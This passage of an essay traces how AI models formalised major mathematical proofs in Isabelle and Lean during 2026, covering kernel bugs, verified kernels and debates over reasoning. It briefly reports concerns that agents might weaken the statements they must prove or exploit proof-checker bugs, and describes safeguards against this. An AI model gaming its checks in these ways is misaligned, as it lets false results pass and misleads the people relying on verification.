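The reply seems right about whether the theorems are true. Somebody who read only the 199 definitions in the Isabelle topology project, and the 195 statements that correspond to Munkres's, could have caught the loose definition, the mislabelled lemma and the missing clause without reading any proofs. Reading thousands of lines of proof is also a poor way to find a bug in a kernel. Proofs can still give useful warnings, as when a deep theorem about countdowns has a three-line proof. The reply also doesn't answer Paulson's last objection,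 because a reader who wants to know why a theorem holds needs a proof that a person can follow. That is a reason to clean up the proofs people care about, but hardly a reason to read all of them. Paulson himself had accepted a 200-terabyte computer proof in 2023.

### What had changed in his view

In July 2025 Paulson would have been surprised if a free chatbot had managed a long proof about shears. By April 2026 he took it for granted that Claude could write long proofs, and said that people could now formalise mathematics much faster. He no longer complained about plausible-sounding narrative, which matters little when Isabelle checks the work. He still believed that nobody should trust the proofs blindly and still wanted them to be readable.

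Paulson didn't discuss whether Claude reasons. His experiments bear on the question mainly in its first sense, since Claude produced arguments that held up when Isabelle checked them. They are much weaker evidence on whether Claude was inferring or recalling, because every named theorem was well known and Claude had a written proof to follow for most of them. Feuerbach's theorem is the most suggestive evidence of inference, because Claude had to supply steps that the HOL Light script left out, though it had hints.

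Paulson's list of Claude's uses included "noting that a claim might be false (as stated)". In 2022 he had described this ability as part of mathematical intuition, and expected that giving computers that intuition would remain an open problem for a generation or two. He gave no examples in the slides, so it is unclear how often Claude was right. He made no new forecast either, saying that things were changing so fast that detailed predictions would be foolish.

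## Large machine-written proofs and the remaining doubts, mid to late 2026

Paulson made only one known remark about what language models can do in the months after his April talk. In his 30 July post on the false disproof of the Collatz conjecture, he writes that recent work shows the models to be "quite good at finding counterexamples to conjectures". He links those words to an article on the refutation of the Jacobian conjecture, a famous claim about polynomials, and asks why Collatz shouldn't be next.

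The rest of the post is about how much a kernel should contain. Mathematicians often define things by rules that build them up. For instance, you get the even numbers by starting from 0 and repeatedly adding 2. Lean's kernel includes general rules for such inductive definitions, whereas Isabelle derives them from more basic principles. Isabelle turns the rules for the even numbers into an operation on sets, F(S) = {0} ∪ {n + 2 : n ∈ S}, and defines the even numbers as the smallest set that F leaves unchanged. Paulson calls this derivation "honest toil", after Bertrand Russell, and compares it to breaking rocks. A mistake in the derivation makes a proof fail, whereas a mistake in a kernel rule can make a false proof succeed.

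Two days later de Moura (2026), in *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576*, confirmed what Paulson had heard only as a rumour. The bug was in the Lean kernel's handling of nested inductive types, such as a tree whose branches are stored as a list of trees. Paulson and de Moura differ over independent checkers. Paulson knew of no case in which one had caught an error that a proof assistant's own kernel had missed, and the independent checker Nanoda had missed this one too. De Moura explains that the false proof had passed a week-old version of Nanoda, which had an unrelated bug that was already fixed. An up-to-date copy would presumably have rejected the proof, which would have been the first such case Paulson knew of. The Lean bug does not weaken Paulson's argument for a small kernel, because it was in a part that he would have left out.

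In September Paulson and Angeliki Koutsoukou-Argyraki submitted *A Formalisation of a Special Case of the Union-Closed Conjecture in Isabelle/HOL* (Paulson, 2026). They use a 2021 proof by three mathematicians to illustrate how clearly a formal language can express mathematical reasoning, and their abstract doesn't mention AI. On 26 October he hosted a guest post by Dmitriy Traytel about Claude, under an "AI" tag that his blog didn't have in January. Four days later, in *Tim Smiley* (Paulson, 2026), he told a college anecdote about a logician who had just died. No comment by him has turned up on the formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, OpenAI's autumn papers or the proof of the Riemann hypothesis.

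### Claude's summer on relative arbitrage

Traytel, a computer scientist in Copenhagen, belongs to a project that builds tools for AI agents to use Isabelle. One, by Kevin Kappelmann, gives an agent much the same live view of a proof that a person has in Isabelle's editor. In *A Summer with Claude and Relative Arbitrage*, Traytel (2026) describes looking for a job that Claude could do over his summer holiday. He wanted a subject remote enough that he wouldn't feel the urge to check on the agent every hour.

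He chose a paper that his second cousin Misha Shkolnikov wrote with Jou-Hua Lai and H. Mete Soner, because it was recent and had a fairly short proof. A relative arbitrage is a way of investing that is certain to do at least as well as the whole market and has some chance of doing better. Traytel describes himself as "quite clueless" about this kind of mathematics.

Claude Fable 5 drafted as much as its usage limits allowed. Claude Opus 5 then took over, working from the proof so far and Fable's notes and plans. Traytel's main prompt was little more than the paper's web address and an instruction to formalise it. He followed it with "numerous encouragements to keep going" and an occasional suggestion to look in the Archive of Formal Proofs before formalising a new concept. After three weeks of nearly non-stop work, he had a finished Isabelle proof of the paper's main theorem, more than 100,000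 lines long.

In April Paulson had helped Claude with the harder jobs. Traytel's help, as he describes it, was limited to nagging Claude and pointing it to the library, so his experiment is better evidence that Claude can carry out a long formalisation by itself. The difficulties he mentions at this stage are practical ones, namely tight usage limits and an agent that had to be told to continue.

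Claude did have the authors' proof to follow, so it only had to fill in the argument, not find one. The theorem also has what Traytel calls "a rather complex statement", so the formal version could contain a mistake that no kernel can detect. Traytel can read the Isabelle and Shkolnikov knows the finance, so together they are well placed to look for one.

### From Fermat to the Riemann hypothesis

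A far larger Lean proof followed on 4 September, when Anthropic announced that an internal model had formalised Fermat's Last Theorem, which says that aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ has no solution in positive whole numbers when n is 3 or more. The model wrote 13.4 million lines in 11 days. Kevin Buzzard, who has a five-year grant to formalise the theorem himself, reports in Xena's *FLT* (2026) that he compiled the code, ran a tool called comparator on it, and found that "it checks out". The new argument covers only prime exponents from 17 upwards, and other people had already formalised the cases 3, 5, 7, 11 and 13 as part of a result about a wider class of primes.

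Thomas Hales proved the Kepler conjecture, on the densest way to stack equal balls, and then led the project to formalise his proof. According to *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* (Hales, 2026), the formalisation took people about 20 work-years and came to roughly 500,000 lines. At the same rate, the Fermat proof would have taken more than 500 work-years, although machines tend to use more lines for the same mathematics.

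By October mathematicians could run such projects themselves. Armstrong lists seven formalisations that he and his collaborators finished in two or three weeks. Formalising one of his own papers, which is 145 pages long, took about 36 hours. One agent manages up to twelve others. It maps the proof as a network of statements, writes the most important ones in Lean and freezes them, so that the other agents can't make the job easier by changing what they have to prove. A cheap model does much of the writing and gets about 80% of it right, and stronger models repair the rest. *Lean for the working mathematician* (Taylor, 2026) gives instructions for any mathematician who subscribes to a leading model.

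All these projects started from written proofs. Since the summer, AI has also proved theorems that nobody had proved before. On 8 September OpenAI announced that its internal model had settled a question about the Navier–Stokes equations for fluid flow by showing that a flow under a smooth outside force can break down in finite time. Guillen (2026) recounts in *Happy, those able to know the causes of things* that a day earlier Tristan Buckmaster had announced a similar result for the simpler Euler equations, found with Levent Alpöge, and had accused OpenAI of misconduct. OpenAI's 722 papers followed on 6 October. The models spent an average of three hours on each result, according to the company's figures in Proofs and Prompts' *Human skepticism and formal verification* (2026).

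On 20 November Alpöge released Claude's proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 claim about where a certain function equals zero. The positions of these zeros govern how the prime numbers are spread out. Four years earlier, Buzzard had called such proofs science fiction.

Some of this work came from non-specialists. Abramov (2026), in *How I Vibed a Proof of Conway's Conjecture*, describes spending a month of free time, as a self-declared "math noob", on a 50-year-old problem of John Conway's. The problem concerns the omnific integers, a huge extension of the whole numbers that includes infinite ones. Conway's conjecture is that if ab = cd, then there are omnific integers e, f, g and h with a = ef, b = gh, c = eg and d = fh. This is easy for ordinary whole numbers. For example, 4 × 15 = 6 × 10 splits into e = 2, f = 2, g = 3 and h = 5. Abramov's agents produced a Lean proof for the omnific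 integers.

### Fluent, invented, inflated

The complaint that models write fluently but unreliably still holds for their prose. Idrissi (2026), in *YAPOAI (Yet Another Post on AI)*, often uses models in mathematical research and finds that they "still need considerable supervision". Idrissi asks two or three other models to find the fault in a promising argument, then reads it critically, because agreement between models doesn't establish that the argument is right. OpenAI withdrew three of its 722 papers over a sign error, and according to Xena none of the three came with Lean code. When a checker verifies the work, errors waste time and money. Armstrong plans for a fifth of his cheapest model's work to be wrong, but this doesn't make the finished proofs less reliable.

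The objection that models invent proofs has held up less well. A careless reader could miss the made-up theorems in the 2025 Olympiad test, but a finished Lean or Isabelle proof can't rely on a lemma that doesn't exist. The written paper that accompanies the code may still be wrong. In their criticism of OpenAI's Navier–Stokes paper, Bastounis and colleagues also show that resolving the ambiguities of mathematical prose is, in general, harder than the halting problem, the standard example of a question that no program can answer in every case. Their result covers all possible texts, and human translators face the same ambiguities, so it is weak evidence about any one paper. Bastounis and colleagues concede that if somebody has already put the statement into Lean correctly, a proof that Lean accepts establishes it, even if that proof has nothing to do with the written argument.

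Claims by AI companies deserve more suspicion, and Novaknown's *Machines Verify Claude's Riemann Hypothesis Proof That No Human Has Read* (2026) gives some of the reasons. In 2025 OpenAI said that GPT-5 had solved ten open Erdős problems. The answers were already in print, and the mathematician who runs the list of problems called the claim "a dramatic misrepresentation". Terence Tao has counted 32 Erdős problems that AI solved, but earlier papers already contained 14 of the solutions. These exaggerations concerned novelty, which a proof assistant's kernel cannot check.

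The large claims of autumn 2026 have stood up better because outsiders could test them. Buzzard ran the Fermat code himself, and six checkers passed the Riemann proof. Goldberg (2026), in *Mathematics and AI*, writes that she did not believe AI could solve major problems until she saw it herself at the end of July. By September she thought it undeniable, because models had solved some problems that she had tried and failed to solve. It is harder for outsiders to establish how much people helped. Udinmwen (2026), in *A famous 129-page proof became 13 million lines of code*, reports Anthropic's own statement that the Fermat proof needed only limited human guidance. Buzzard wonders whether the company spent more than his £1 million grant.

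### Do the new proofs show reasoning?

If reasoning means producing arguments that hold up when checked, the models reason. Their proofs of the Riemann hypothesis and Conway's conjecture pass the checkers, and no person had proved either one. The remaining dispute is whether the models infer or recall, and sceptics have two serious arguments left.

One objection is that the models have read everything. Goldberg, who is no longer a doubter, calls it a key ingredient that they "have ingested the entire corpus of all past work in mathematics". The objection is strong for the Fermat proof, which in Buzzard's view "just faithfully follows the early literature", and for Traytel's, since Claude had the paper. It also explains the 14 Erdős solutions that were already in print, and it's a good reason to doubt that a problem is really open when few people have worked on it. It is weak for the Riemann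 hypothesis, because thousands of mathematicians had looked for a proof for over a century and a half, and a published one would hardly have gone unnoticed. The models may well have recalled every technique they used, but anyone who counts a new combination of known techniques as recall must say the same of most human proofs.

The other sceptical argument is that a program can guess repeatedly, use a checker to discard the failures, and eventually produce a valid proof without making any inferences. Suppose a proof requires 20 intermediate claims, and at each stage the model has ten candidates, of which one is useful. The model would face 10²⁰ combinations if it could test only complete proofs, but 200 trials would be enough if it got feedback at every stage on which candidate was useful.

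A kernel checks only whether a claim follows from what came before, not whether it helps complete the proof. In the proof about even numbers, Isabelle would accept both m + n = 2a + 2b + 0 and m + n = 2(a + b), but only the second brings the proof closer to its end. The model chooses between valid steps, or follows a human proof if it has one. An open problem has no such proof, and the longer the argument, the better the model's choices must be for the search to finish.

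So a weaker version of the search objection still holds. The agent found the proof with its checker, notes and retries, and the model alone might not have. More than half of OpenAI's 722 papers came without Lean code, and its 2025 Olympiad model worked without tools, so a proof checker isn't essential to the models' success, though their developers may use other filters. Abramov's case makes it hard to credit the user, because a person who did not know the mathematics could choose the problem and keep the agents working, but could hardly have supplied the argument.

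"Inference" seems the better word for what the models did on the open problems, but the proofs alone can't establish that the models were inferring. Nobody in this debate has proposed a test that both sides would accept.

### Trusting and reading millions of lines

Hales values mathematics above all for its consistency and reliability, and he begins examining Lean's reliability with its logic. He cites a 1997 paper in which B. Werner shows that ordinary set theory can be translated into Lean's kind of logic, and that a version of that logic can be translated back into set theory with some extra axioms about very large infinities. A contradiction in the logic would therefore mean a contradiction in that strengthened set theory, and few mathematicians expect one.

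The bugs of summer 2026 were in the programs, where this argument gives no protection. *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (de Moura, 2026) describes the response. Lean now comes with four extra kernels. Claude wrote one of them, con-leche, and proved it consistent under heavy supervision by Joachim Breitner. Lean's official kernel checked that proof, which makes the assurance circular. De Moura says con-leche isn't bulletproof, because the compiler that builds it may have bugs, so Lean also ships a version in another programming language. A false theorem would have to get past several programs with different weaknesses.

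People used con-leche on the Riemann proof within days of its release. Breitner (2026) writes in *Riemann con leche* that he has not yet seen an agent try to exploit a bug in Lean without being asked. Paulson's fear in April that an LLM might do so remains reasonable, but one person searching the original 17.5 million lines for such a trick, at five seconds a line, would need about twelve years of full-time work.

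The case for readable proofs is stronger when the aim is understanding. According to Huxiu's *陶哲轩在“害怕”什么？* (2026), a Chinese press report on Hales's post, Hales and Tao worry about whether people will still understand why proofs hold, as well as whether the chain of checks deserves trust. Benjamin Friedman, writing for Proofs and Prompts, believes results that Lean has verified but calls this "basically an appeal to authority", because he has not convinced himself that they are true. Most mathematicians likewise accept the human proof of Fermat's Last Theorem without having read it in full, but they can ask somebody who has.

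Length was less of an obstacle than it had seemed. *News from the front lines of AI disruption* (Dehaye, 2026) follows the Riemann proof through its first week. Volunteers cut it to 13.7 million lines, and on 25 November it was replaced by a readable edition of 478,000 lines, made at Anthropic with Claude. That is slightly shorter than the formal proof of the Kepler conjecture. Paulson had tidied a much smaller port mostly by hand, so his demand for readable proofs has become easier to meet, at least as far as length goes.

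A reader would still need about 17 working weeks to get through the new edition at the same pace. In the two days after it appeared, contributors merged more than 2,000 further changes, but the number of definitions and lemmas the theorem depends on fell by only 1.5%. Dehaye, a mathematician who once worked on the same function, doesn't find the edition elegant and thinks a much shorter proof will take a new mathematical idea.
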